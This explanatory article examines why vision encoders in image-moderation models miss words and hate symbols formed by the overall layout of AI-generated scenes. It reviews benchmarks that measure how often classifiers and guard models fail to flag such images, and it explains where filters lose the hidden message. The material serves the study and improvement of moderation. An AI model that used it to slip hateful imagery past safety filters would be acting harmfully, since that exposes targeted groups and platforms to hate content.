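# Why vision encoders in moderation models miss content that depends on global structure

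## How image moderation uses vision encoders

Image moderation means screening pictures for material that a platform or developer does not allow, such as sexual images, gore or hate symbols. Software does much of this work, usually in two steps. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and then a small classifier or a language model uses those numbers to decide whether the picture is acceptable. The encoder is often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, or a related model such as SigLIP or EVA-CLIP. CLIP and its relatives are called CLIP-style encoders.

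These encoders describe scenes and objects well, but they often miss a word or symbol formed by the large-scale arrangement of a scene, even when people notice it at a glance or by squinting. The best-known example is a harmless AI-generated picture of people walking along a rainy street. A Reddit user posted it on 18 September 2023, according to Know Your Meme's *Hidden Imagery In AI Art*. Artnet News describes seven figures in smart evening wear who look ordinary at first. When the viewer squints or shrinks the picture, their dark clothes form the word OBEY. People make these hidden-pattern images by guiding an image generator with an outline of the pattern. The ordinary content, here the street, is the surface scene, and the larger word, symbol or object is the hidden message.

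When a picture hides a word or digit in its overall layout, models tend to describe only the surface scene. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision-language models (VLMs, language models that also receive the output of a vision encoder) on 260 harmless pictures, each hiding a single digit, and prompted them to identify it. The answers mostly described the surface scene, and every model named the digit in fewer than 10% of the pictures. Following a picture through the encoder helps explain why.

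### From pixels to an embedding

The standard versions of CLIP take a square input 224 pixels on a side, so software first shrinks the picture and crops it. When a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is shrunk, each remaining pixel represents about 180 of the original ones. A central square crop also discards a quarter of the width. If a four-letter word ran from edge to edge, the crop would remove half of the first letter and half of the last before the image reached the encoder.

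The encoder then cuts the square into patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced this design, the vision transformer, by adapting the transformer architecture behind modern language models. An image of height *H* and width *W*, cut into patches of side *P*, yields

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. The names of the models record the patch size. ViT-L/14 is a "large" vision transformer with patches of 14 pixels, and at 224 pixels it works on a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. ViT-B/32, a smaller "base" model with patches of 32 pixels, has a 7 by 7 grid, or 49 patches. In a picture where OBEY fills the full width, each letter is at most 56 pixels wide. That is four patches across in ViT-L/14 and fewer than two in ViT-B/32.

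A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours is a list of 588 numbers. A learned linear map turns this list into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the model adds a position embedding, a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. At the start of training, the position embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out. The model also adds a class token to the sequence, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and is used to collect a summary of the image.

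Next comes self-attention, the step in which patches exchange information. From every vector the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and replaces the vector's content with the correspondingly weighted mixture of values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

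Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. A small network then processes each vector separately. These two steps repeat in every layer, 24 times in ViT-L/14 and 12 times in ViT-B/32.

Self-attention in a vision transformer directly connects every pair of tokens from the first layer on. With 256 patches and the class token, there are about 66,000 ordered pairs, so a patch on the left edge of the O can affect one on the right edge of the Y in the first layer. In a convolutional network, the older design, each layer mixes only nearby pixels, and information from distant regions is combined only many layers later. A vision transformer's architecture therefore allows it to register a word that spans the picture, but training may not reward this.

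After the last layer, CLIP projects the class token's vector to its final length, 768 numbers for ViT-L/14 and 512 for ViT-B/32. This vector is the embedding, the encoder's representation of the whole image. ViT-L/14 reduces 150,528 input values to 768, a factor of 196, so the embedding cannot keep all the information in the image.

### What training rewards

Training determines what goes. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. The training is contrastive: in a batch of image-caption pairs, the embedding of each image should lie closer to its own caption than to anyone else's, and each caption closer to its own image. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image *i*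 and caption *j* (1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), the loss over a batch of *n* pairs is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image *i* is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption *i* is much more similar to its own image than to the other images. The temperature τ, also learned, sets how sharply the loss penalises wrong pairs that are nearly as similar as the right one. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

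CLIP's training loss rewards the image encoder for capturing whatever helps to tell one caption from another, and captions mostly name the salient contents of a scene. The encoder doesn't have to keep a complete record of the picture. The loss also puts images and text into one shared space, which made CLIP convenient for moderation. To test a picture for a concept, a developer can embed a phrase describing the concept and measure its similarity to the picture, with no further training.

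The approach is still current. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks versions of SigLIP 2 in the top nine places. The highest-ranked version divides 512-pixel images into 1,024 patches, four times as many as ViT-L/14 uses at 224 pixels.

### Local detail and global structure

The difference between the coats and the word needs an exact statement, and patches supply one. Cut a picture into patches, put them back in random order, and see what a viewer can still tell. Whatever meaning survives was local. In symbols, let $p_1,\dots,p_N$ be the patches and *f* some fact about the picture. The fact is local if

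$$f(p_1,\dots,p_N) = f(p_{\pi(1)},\dots,p_{\pi(N)})$$

for every reordering π. Shuffle the OBEY picture and scraps of dark cloth, wet pavement and street light remain, enough for a fair guess that it showed people in a city at night. The word is gone.

Shuffling small patches also destroys medium-sized features that aren't global structure. In a street scene, for example, a pedestrian's face may cover several patches. Repeating the test with larger tiles separates the two. Swapping the quarters of the image leaves most faces whole but still breaks up OBEY. Global structure is therefore the arrangement of parts across a large share of the image.

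Researchers can run the same test on an encoder by comparing the embeddings of the original and shuffled pictures. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) explains that transformer blocks don't depend on the order of their patches, so arrangement can affect the output only through position embeddings. Without position embeddings, the two pictures would produce identical outputs. When they are present and shuffling still barely changes the output, the encoder must be relying mostly on local detail. A large change is harder to interpret. Shuffling may have kept the encoder from recognizing a word that spanned the image, or just the faces, or the encoder may be responding to an input unlike anything in its training data.

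### From embedding to verdict

Moderation systems use the encoder's output in three main ways. The simplest is to compare it with a fixed list of concepts. The safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, works this way, and CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP ViT-L/14 as its parent model. *DiffGuard* (2024) describes how the checker embeds the finished image and computes its cosine similarity to 17 stored vectors, one for each unwanted concept. Each concept has its own threshold, and the software blacks out the image if any similarity score exceeds its threshold. The developers released the vectors without saying which concepts they represent. natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's page on the sharing platform Hugging Face, explains that hiding the concepts makes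 the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The checker cannot flag an image whose embedding is not close to one of the 17 vectors, even if a person would recognize unwanted content in it.

A developer can also train a classifier on top of the encoder. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built the widely used Q16 this way in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. They first compared each image with two handwritten prompts, one saying that the image is about something positive and the other that it is about something negative. This worked about as well as conventional networks trained on the task, but it missed too many inappropriate images. So they kept CLIP frozen and used an optimiser to adjust the two text embeddings directly, without requiring them to match actual sentences. The training examples came from a database of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had rated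 for moral content. Images with an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate, and those above 3.5 as counterexamples.

Q16 exceeded 90% accuracy with only sixty training images. With the full training set of 1,506, the version with 16-pixel patches reached 96.3% and the version with 32-pixel patches reached 94.5%, though this difference was within the spread of the results. The best conventional network reached 85%. When Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, it flagged some 40,000, including pictures with extremist symbols on bags and uniforms. It can therefore detect some symbols, at least when they appear as ordinary objects in the scene. Schramowski and colleagues intended Q16 to help people document datasets, and advised against deleting images based on its output alone. Q16 has since become a routine test for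 unsafe images. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for example, uses it to judge generated images.

Q16 is a very simple classifier once CLIP has done its part. With all vectors scaled to length one, the probability it assigns to "inappropriate" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1 - z_0)\cdot v}}$$

where *v* is the image embedding and $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the two learned prompts. The verdict depends only on which side of a flat boundary *v* falls. This makes Q16 a close cousin of the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the output of a frozen encoder to find out what information is available there. A probe learns one weight per number in the embedding plus a constant, and nothing else. It cannot do much reasoning of its own, so when it succeeds, the credit belongs to the encoder.

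The newest systems pass the encoder's output to a language model and prompt it for a judgement. Many pass on the individual patch vectors, so the language model receives more than a single summary of the image. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, a small VLM. It receives an image and a written policy, is asked whether the image violates the policy, and must begin its answer with Yes or No. The relative likelihood of those two words gives a continuous score, so each operator can choose how strict to be. Google trained the model on three policies, for sexual content, dangerous content and violence. Users can write others, such as one against hate symbols, but the model has not been trained specifically for them. Google also excludes from the model's scope any harm that comes from the interaction between an image and text laid over it.

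The VLM design is the most flexible of the three because operators can instruct the model in writing to search for hidden words. But the instruction goes to the language model, so it does not change the encoder's output unless the system encodes the picture again in another form.

### Which systems disclose their encoder

Among the older open tools, the safety checker and Q16 both use CLIP, and Q16's code defaults to ViT-L/14. Qu and colleagues found a vision transformer in every open-source system they tested. The VLM families LLaVA and CogVLM also use CLIP's vision transformer.

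Developers of newer guards, which are VLMs built for moderation, tend to name the parent model and leave the encoder to the parent's documentation. *ShieldGemma 2* identifies its base as Gemma 3 4B. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released on 29 April 2025 according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025), is a cut-down Llama 4 Scout. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that Llama Guard 4 shares its vision encoder with Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, but does not name the encoder. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), GuardReasoner-VL derives from Qwen2.5-VL, and SafeLLaVA adds a module for harmful images to the LLaVA architecture. A guard's parent model is useful evidence of which encoder it uses, though the developer may have retrained that encoder.

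According to Meta's page, Llama Guard 4 is meant for classifying text and images together, not images alone, and it does not support images made with generative AI. Almost all hidden-pattern images like the OBEY picture are made that way, so a platform that relied on Llama Guard 4 to catch them would be using it outside its stated purpose.

Qu and colleagues tested four commercial services: OpenAI's Omni moderation model, Google's SafeSearch and two from Microsoft. They identify encoders only for the open-source systems, so researchers have to infer why the commercial ones fail from how they behave.

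### Where the hidden message can get lost

A hidden message can be lost at the input, in the encoder, or at the readout, the step that turns the encoder's output into a verdict. Each kind of loss needs a different fix. Better training of the encoder, for instance, cannot recover a word that cropping has already removed.

Loss at the input is the easiest to check, because a person can look at the resized image. If OBEY is still legible at 224 pixels, the loss happens at a later stage. Shrinking is unlikely to be the cause for this sort of image, because the word becomes easier to see in a small copy. Cropping and tiling are more likely causes. Llama Guard 4 divides a large image into tiles of 336 pixels and adds one copy of the whole image, shrunk to the same size. A word that spans several tiles is intact only in that copy.

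Linear probes can test whether an encoder loses information. Researchers train a probe to distinguish embeddings of pictures that contain a given hidden message from embeddings of pictures that don't, then test it on new pictures. If the probe succeeds, the information reached the embedding. Failure is weaker evidence of loss, because the message might be present in a form that no linear boundary can separate, or in the patch vectors but not in the final embedding.

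Moderation tests can be scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful images that a system flags with the share of harmless images that it passes. A system that flags every image scores 50%, the same as a coin toss, and so does a system that passes every image. Other measures can make these useless systems look good. Qu and colleagues report as accuracy the share of hateful images that a system flags, so a system that flags everything would score 100%. Under ordinary accuracy, a system that passes everything would score 99% if one image in a hundred is harmful.

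A moderation model can miss harmful content even when its vision encoder has captured the relevant information, because the model fails to use that information in its verdict. Results in *SingGuard* (2026) suggest that this happens even with ordinary content. The paper compares moderation models, or guards, that receive only the image, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful images a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Llama Guard 3 Vision scores 0.83 on sexual images but 0.0025 on weapons, while two other guards score about 0.9 on the same weapon images. Vision encoders usually represent objects like guns well, so the fault is more likely in what the guard learned to do with the encoder's output. *SingGuard* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends training on a balanced set of images. However, the guards do not all share an encoder, so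 the comparison cannot rule out a weakness there.

The other result comes from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which examines a guard that writes out its reasoning before it decides. When it gives its verdict, the guard directs almost none of its attention to the image. The image may still have influenced the verdict, because some of its content may have entered the written reasoning earlier. But if the reasoning describes only a street and some coats, a verdict based on that text will miss the word, even if the encoder registered it.

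## What moderation models fail to see

Within two months of the OBEY picture, people were using the same technique to spread hate. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) describes how users of the message board 4chan hid an antisemitic caricature, Nazi symbols and slogans in AI-generated scenes, and encouraged others to make more. *Propaganda for Fun*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism, gives further examples from Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok. In one, people crossing a body of water form a call for mass deportation. In another, a winter cabin contains a skull emblem that white supremacists often use.

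The practice has also spread offline. On 20 April 2024, a white supremacist group in Michigan rented three roadside billboards near Detroit. One showed what ADL describes as an AI-generated mountain range with Hitler's image in it. The billboard company apologised and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". It did not say whether those filters were software, people or both, and the other billboards carried coded phrases that could have passed for different reasons.

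These reports show that people make such images and post them on large platforms, but not how common the images are or how often automated moderation misses them. 4chan and Gab are known for light moderation, so an image that stays up there may not have evaded any filter. Measuring the miss rate requires a set of images with known hidden messages, and three research groups have each built one.

### Shape answers and scene answers

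The earliest of the three benchmarks had little to do with hate. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, wanted to know whether VLMs recognise a shape when the parts of a scene form it. Their benchmark, IllusionBench, contains about 32,500 generated images in three groups. The first hides objects from 16 classes, the second hides the logos of 21 brands, and the third hides icons from six broad categories, such as animals. Each shape appears in 11 kinds of scene, including forests, oceans and medieval villages. (Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated benchmark on visual illusions in general.)

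Hemmat and colleagues asked fourteen models to pick the hidden shape from a list, and separately to name the scene. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right term. Most models found the shape in only 10% to 30% of the images, and nearly all did better on the scene. The shapes fell into three groups, and random guessing would score about 6% on objects, 5% on logos and 17% on icons, so the lower end of that range is close to chance. GPT-4o had the highest shape score in all three groups.

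Two design choices make the result more convincing. Before the main test, the researchers showed each model the bare outlines and kept only those it could name, so a model lost no points for not knowing a logo. IllusionBench also scored shape and scene separately, so a model could get full marks on both. Older tests of this kind gave an image one shape and one conflicting texture and made the model choose between them, which penalised a model that saw both.

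Sixty people who checked samples of the images identified the shapes about 96% to 97% of the time. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the models' scores, because the annotators first saw an explanation of the task and several solved examples. But models still scored lower than people when they were given solved examples too. With up to eight examples in the prompt, they still tended to name the scene, and most did no better, or did worse, when an example contained the same shape.

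The paper also notes that malicious users could "hypothetically" exploit this weakness to get hateful material past content filters, which people on 4chan had by then been trying to do for about a year.

### How many hidden hate images models flag

Qu and colleagues tested moderation directly. They combined 62 hateful messages, 23 of them slurs or short phrases and 39 pictures of symbols, with each of 30 harmless scenes to make 1,860 images. Three members of the research team then checked whether the message was visible in each image. If most of them could make it out straight away in the original, the image counted as high visibility. They checked the remaining images again in blurred and shrunken versions, and if the message appeared only then, the image counted as low visibility.

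The team dropped 289 images in which nobody could find a complete message. Of the remaining 1,571 hateful images, they rated 1,031 as high visibility and 540 as low. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). But they were experts who knew the list of possible messages, so "high visibility" means that a prepared viewer sees the message at once, while an ordinary user scrolling past might not.

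The table gives the percentage of images each model flagged. "Plain" pictures show the message openly, and "hidden" refers to the 1,571 hidden-pattern images. For the three VLMs at the bottom, the hidden scores are averages over three short yes-or-no prompts.

| Model | Plain text | Hidden text | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 |
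| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation API | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft Image Moderation API | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 0.5 | 43.6 | 0.7 |

No model caught even a quarter of the hidden messages. Q16 came closest, with 20.9% of the text and 24.5% of the symbols. The best VLM results on the short prompts were 3.0% for text, from Gemini 2, and 4.6% for symbols, from LLaVA-1.5. (The paper's prose gives 3.4% and 6%, which doesn't match its own table.)

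Qu and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that walked the models through the steps a person might take, such as ignoring fine detail and looking for the larger pattern. This raised LLaVA-Next to 10.2% on text and 9.0% on symbols, the highest VLM scores in the study, but lowered GPT-4o to 0.4% on both.

Low visibility accounts for only part of the failure. On the high-visibility images, which the annotators had read without help, LLaVA-Next reached 17.0% for text and 10.4% for symbols with the longer prompt. Gemini 2 reached 7.2% and 5.4% with the short prompts. On the low-visibility images, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 flagged almost nothing.

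### Blind to the pattern, or indifferent to the message

Some of these models miss all or nearly all of the plain texts, so their results in the hidden columns don't show that they are blind to large-scale structure. OpenAI's Omni model flagged one of the 23 plain texts and one of the 39 plain symbols, and Google's SafeSearch and Microsoft's Image Moderation API flagged none of the plain texts. A model that lets a slur through when the slur is the whole picture would presumably also let it through when it is hidden in a forest scene, however good its vision.

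Policy coverage explains at least part of the failure of these three services. Their developers may not have trained them to treat such text and symbols as violations, or may have set a very high threshold for flagging them. For Omni, Qu and colleagues counted any "unsafe" verdict as a hit because they found no explicit hate category. The test doesn't show whether these services could perceive the hidden message.

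Evidence for a perceptual failure has to come from models that recognise the messages when they are shown plainly. Microsoft's Multimodal Moderation API flagged 17 of the 39 plain symbols, but only about two of the 967 hidden ones. The Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged 15 of the 23 plain texts and 3.3% of the hidden ones. GPT-4o's detection rate dropped the most, from 100% on plain messages to 2.3% on hidden text and 3.2% on hidden symbols. Its perfect score on plain messages is partly a result of how they were selected, because Qu and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen the candidates and discarded any that it didn't classify as hateful. Gemini 2 wasn't used in the selection, so it is a fairer test. It flagged nearly nine in ten plain messages and fewer than one in twenty hidden ones.

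Q16's results are harder to interpret because the test contained no harmless images. Q16 appears to have kept almost a third of its ability to detect the messages, but we don't know how often it would flag the same scenes without hidden text. That rate may be high. Q16 flagged 23.4% of the high-visibility texts and only slightly fewer of the low-visibility ones, 19.1%, although the annotators needed a blurred or shrunken copy to read the second group. If Q16 were reacting mainly to the hidden text, its score should have fallen further. Some of its hits may therefore be responses to the surface scene, such as a damaged building.

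The same doubt applies to LLaVA-Next. It flagged 10.2% of the hidden texts with the longer prompt and 8.7% of the plain texts with the short prompts. The longer prompt mentioned illusions and hidden messages, which probably made the model more likely to answer yes, since hiding a slur is unlikely to make it easier to read.

A separate experiment supports this reading. Qu and colleagues asked the VLMs to name the hidden message instead of judging it, and used another language model to mark the answers. On samples of 300 answers per message type, its marks matched those of human graders at least 94% of the time. LLaVA-Next identified 1.5% of the hidden texts and 0.2% of the symbols, far fewer than it had flagged.

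The same experiment included pictures with hidden digits, which are harmless, so hate policies don't apply to them. GPT-4o named 7.4% of the digits, compared with 5.6% of the hateful texts and 6.5% of the symbols. It should have done much better on the digits if reluctance to discuss hateful content were the main obstacle, so this model's failure is mostly one of perception.

Qu and colleagues reported the weakness to the companies concerned. The commercial services may have changed since they were tested, so the scores may not reflect their current performance.

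### Words made of objects and words made of scenes

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separated reading from judging from the start. Its benchmark, CamHarmTI, has more than 4,500 posts, each with a picture and a caption. The picture hides one word of a harmful phrase, and the rest appears at the top or bottom. Without the hidden word, the post is meant to look harmless. In one example, a family on a beach, with their hair, clothes and picnic mats, forms the word "die".

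CamHarmTI hides words in three ways. In object-formed text, things such as seashells or leaves form the letters. In compositional text, the arrangement of the whole scene forms the word, as in the OBEY picture. In luminance-modulated text, parts of an ordinary picture are darkened in the shape of letters. As a control, Li and colleagues also showed every model the same words in black on white.

To rule out gaps in policy coverage, each model was first shown the phrases as text only, with and without the missing word. A post stayed in that model's test set only if the model judged the complete phrase harmful and the incomplete one harmless. If the model then let the picture through, the reason could not be that it considered the phrase harmless. This check left each model with a somewhat different set of posts, so small differences between the models' results mean little.

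The next table shows how often seven of the twelve VLMs read the word correctly, in per cent, with the human scores for comparison.

| Reader | Black on white | Object-formed | Compositional | Luminance-modulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 100.0 | 90.6 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 84.4 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
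| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 100.0 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 77.2 | 69.8 | 0.4 | 7.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 76.3 | 54.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| People told to look for a word | – | 97.0 | 95.75 | 98.25 |

Eleven of the twelve models read between 54% and 91% of the object-formed words. The exception, Janus-pro, read 28.8%, but it could read only half of the words in black on white. No model read more than 2.1% of the compositional text, and Kimi-VL read none.

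LLaVA-1.5 7B, one of the oldest models in the group, has the highest compositional score. The paper's abstract gives ChatGPT-4o 2.10%, but its results table gives 0.3%, and the supplement to the CVPR 2026 version, also titled *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, gives 0.26%. LLaVA's lead means little because its percentages fit a test set of 194 images, in which case 2.1% is four words.

These results rule out the claim that the models miss all content that depends on global structure. A word made of seashells depends on how the shells are arranged, since no single shell contains a letter and shuffling the picture would destroy the word, yet the models usually recognize it. The likely reason is that shells on sand form clear strokes against a plain background, so the edges of each letter are visible up close. In a compositional picture, the edge of a letter might run along a sleeve, then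 a strand of hair, then a shadow, each of which already has a meaning in the scene. The models miss patterns whose pixels also form a believable scene.

The models missed these words even when the prompt included a warning that the image contained text that might be harmful. Adding three worked examples to the prompt only raised Qwen2.5-VL 72B's score on compositional text from 0.56% to 0.57%. The paper also reports no improvement for LLaVA-1.5 13B and Gemma 3 27B, but their scores with and without examples are identical to two decimal places on every kind of text, which looks more like a copying error than a measurement.

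CamHarmTI also shows that a count of flagged images can be misleading. LLaVA-1.5 13B judged 38.9% of the compositional posts harmful but read the hidden word in only 0.4%, so it reached almost all of its correct verdicts without the word that made the post harmful. Qwen2.5-VL 7B judged about 30% of posts harmful without reading the word, while Qwen3-VL 30B judged only 1.4% harmful overall. The models differ mainly in how readily they flag posts, but a moderator who saw only the verdicts might think LLaVA was the better detector.

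### How well people do

The human scores in the table come from four university students or graduates, who each looked at 300 posts and knew there was a word to find. The models' prompt also mentioned text in the image, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The gap on compositional text is more than 93 percentage points, which is too large for the small number of readers to explain.

A second study by Li and colleagues comes closer to ordinary browsing. It collected 114 responses from people who didn't know that the pictures might hide anything, and asked whether each of six posts was harmful. For compositional text, 71% of answers on phones and 64% on desktops were correct. The gap was widest for luminance-modulated text, at 89% on phones and 68% on desktops. Phones may have helped because a small screen shrinks the picture, though only 17 of the responses came from desktops.

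These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. All six posts were harmful, so a participant who suspected everything would have scored 100%, and the visible part of the phrase may have been enough to raise suspicion. The study doesn't report how many participants read the hidden word. It does suggest that the 95.75% figure applies to people who are searching, and that casual viewers, including hurried human moderators, would miss more.

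The choice of images also widens the gap between people and machines. Li and colleagues checked by hand that people could read the words. They also scored how well each picture hid its word, by comparing how often text-recognition software could read the original and a shrunken copy, and used that score to help choose which pictures to keep. Their benchmark therefore favours images that people can read and software can't. Qu and colleagues likewise kept only images in which people could find the message. Requiring readability makes sense for studying evasion, because a message nobody can read does no harm. But the models' scores on these images aren't their failure rates for all images made with this technique.

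### Larger language models did no better

If the problem were reasoning, a larger language model should help. CamHarmTI includes two pairs of models that allow a rough test: Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion. According to Li and colleagues, the vision encoders within each family share an architecture and are similar in size, so nearly all the extra parameters are in the language model.

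On compositional text, the tenfold increase in size raised Qwen's score from 0.5% to 0.6%, and the larger LLaVA scored lower than the smaller one. Li and colleagues infer that the weakness probably lies in the encoder. The results on object-formed words make this more plausible, because a bigger language model apparently helps when the encoder passes on information it can use. The larger LLaVA read 69.8% of these words, against 54.1% for the smaller one, and the larger Qwen gained about three points.

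The comparison doesn't prove this, though. When both models score almost zero, a small benefit from size wouldn't show up. The encoder may also pass on information about the word that the language model never learned to use. Fine-tuning only the encoder raised the scores sharply, which shows that changing the encoder can fix the problem, but not that the original encoder had lost the word.

### Results from 2026

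Open models have scored similarly on newer test sets. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced FreqBlind, a set of 6,000 images. Half hide the outline of an object, and half hide a four-letter string that is either a real word or a pronounceable non-word. Qwen2.5-VL 7B identified 6.3% of the outlines and 2.6% of the strings in the unaltered images.

FreqBlind also varies how strongly the hidden pattern shapes the picture, at three levels. Qwen read 0.1% of the strings at the weakest level, 0.7% at the middle one and 6.9% at the strongest. For outlines, the figures were 1.1%, 5.5% and 12.3%. Qwen can therefore detect some hidden patterns, and it does better as they become more obvious. At the weakest level, the pattern may survive only as faint changes in brightness, which people could also find hard to see. The strongest level, where Qwen still missed more than 90% of the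 strings, is therefore better evidence of the gap between models and people.

Outlines were easier to identify than strings throughout, and another set of images shows the same difference. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2-VL 2B, on 112 images from the HC-Bench benchmark. It identified 28.6% of the hidden objects but only 5.4% of the hidden text. One possible reason is that a rough outline can be enough to suggest a horse, while reading a word usually requires every letter.

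There is little evidence about the strongest current models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on IllusionBench, CamHarmTI or the hateful images of Qu and colleagues. In July 2026, Chen and Soydaner tested their own detector on the hateful images but reprinted the 2025 scores for the commercial classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested only open models. Researchers have tested somewhat newer models, such as GPT-5.2, on a separate set of hidden characters, but those results don't update the hate-detection scores.

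The old scores may not apply to current models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2 and LLaVA-Next are several generations old, and image understanding has improved since. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026, consistently solve many image problems, although Google's Gemini models did less well.

Improvement on other visual tasks doesn't guarantee that the models now see hidden patterns. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive visual reasoning with 522 tasks, such as deciding whether a rowing boat passed in front of another boat or behind it. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% at its highest effort setting and 6.6% with the images removed, so most of its success depended on the images. A model that fails nearly half of such tasks could plausibly miss a word hidden in a picture of a crowd, but only a direct test would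 show whether it does.

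## How this differs from adversarial perturbation

Researchers have long known about adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, optimised to alter a model's output while people notice little or nothing. A photograph of a bear still looks like a bear to people, but a network labels it a truck. Hidden-pattern images also get past models, but in nearly the opposite way, because people can see the pattern and the model misses it. A defence against one may therefore do nothing about the other.

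### Two opposite errors

Let $M(x)$ be a model's output for a picture *x*, and $H(x)$ the label that people give it. Start with a picture that the model gets right, so that $M(x)=H(x)$. The difference between *x* and an altered version $x'$ is an adversarial perturbation of size at most ε if

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon,\qquad M(x')\neq M(x),\qquad H(x')=H(x).$$

The double bars stand for a distance between pictures, usually the largest change to any single value. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, explain that a bound on this distance applies to each colour separately, so a bound of 8/255 lets no red, green or blue level change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. Another common choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

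Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put only the first two conditions into their definition. The third is an assumption: if the change is small enough, people will read the picture as before. The opposite error occurs when people's reading changes and the model's output does not:

$$M(x')=M(x),\qquad H(x')\neq H(x).$$

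People must still be able to give $x'$ a definite label, so a picture ruined by noise doesn't count. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call the first error excessive sensitivity to changes that don't matter, and the second excessive invariance to changes that do.

A hidden slur is a case of excessive invariance. If $x$ is an ordinary street scene and $x'$ is the same scene rearranged to form the slur, people judge $x$ acceptable and $x'$ hateful, but the moderation model passes both.

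The classification depends on the starting point, though. If *x* is instead the slur in black on white, people call both pictures hateful, but a model like GPT-4o flags only the first, which looks like excessive sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that without a limit on the size of the change, the same picture can count as either error, depending on what it is compared with. A limit removes the ambiguity here because no small change turns black letters on a white page into a picture of a street.

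Some invariance is unavoidable, because an embedding is far smaller than the image it represents. How well a moderation model works depends on which changes the encoder discards.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards, which let them inspect the information that its final decision did not use. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18. Yet they could replace almost everything visible in a picture with content from another class without changing any of the 1,000 class scores. They found nearly the same failure in ResNet-152, a conventional network.

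They trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using the rest. The argument plausibly extends to CLIP, whose contrastive loss is also a cross-entropy, with captions in place of class labels.

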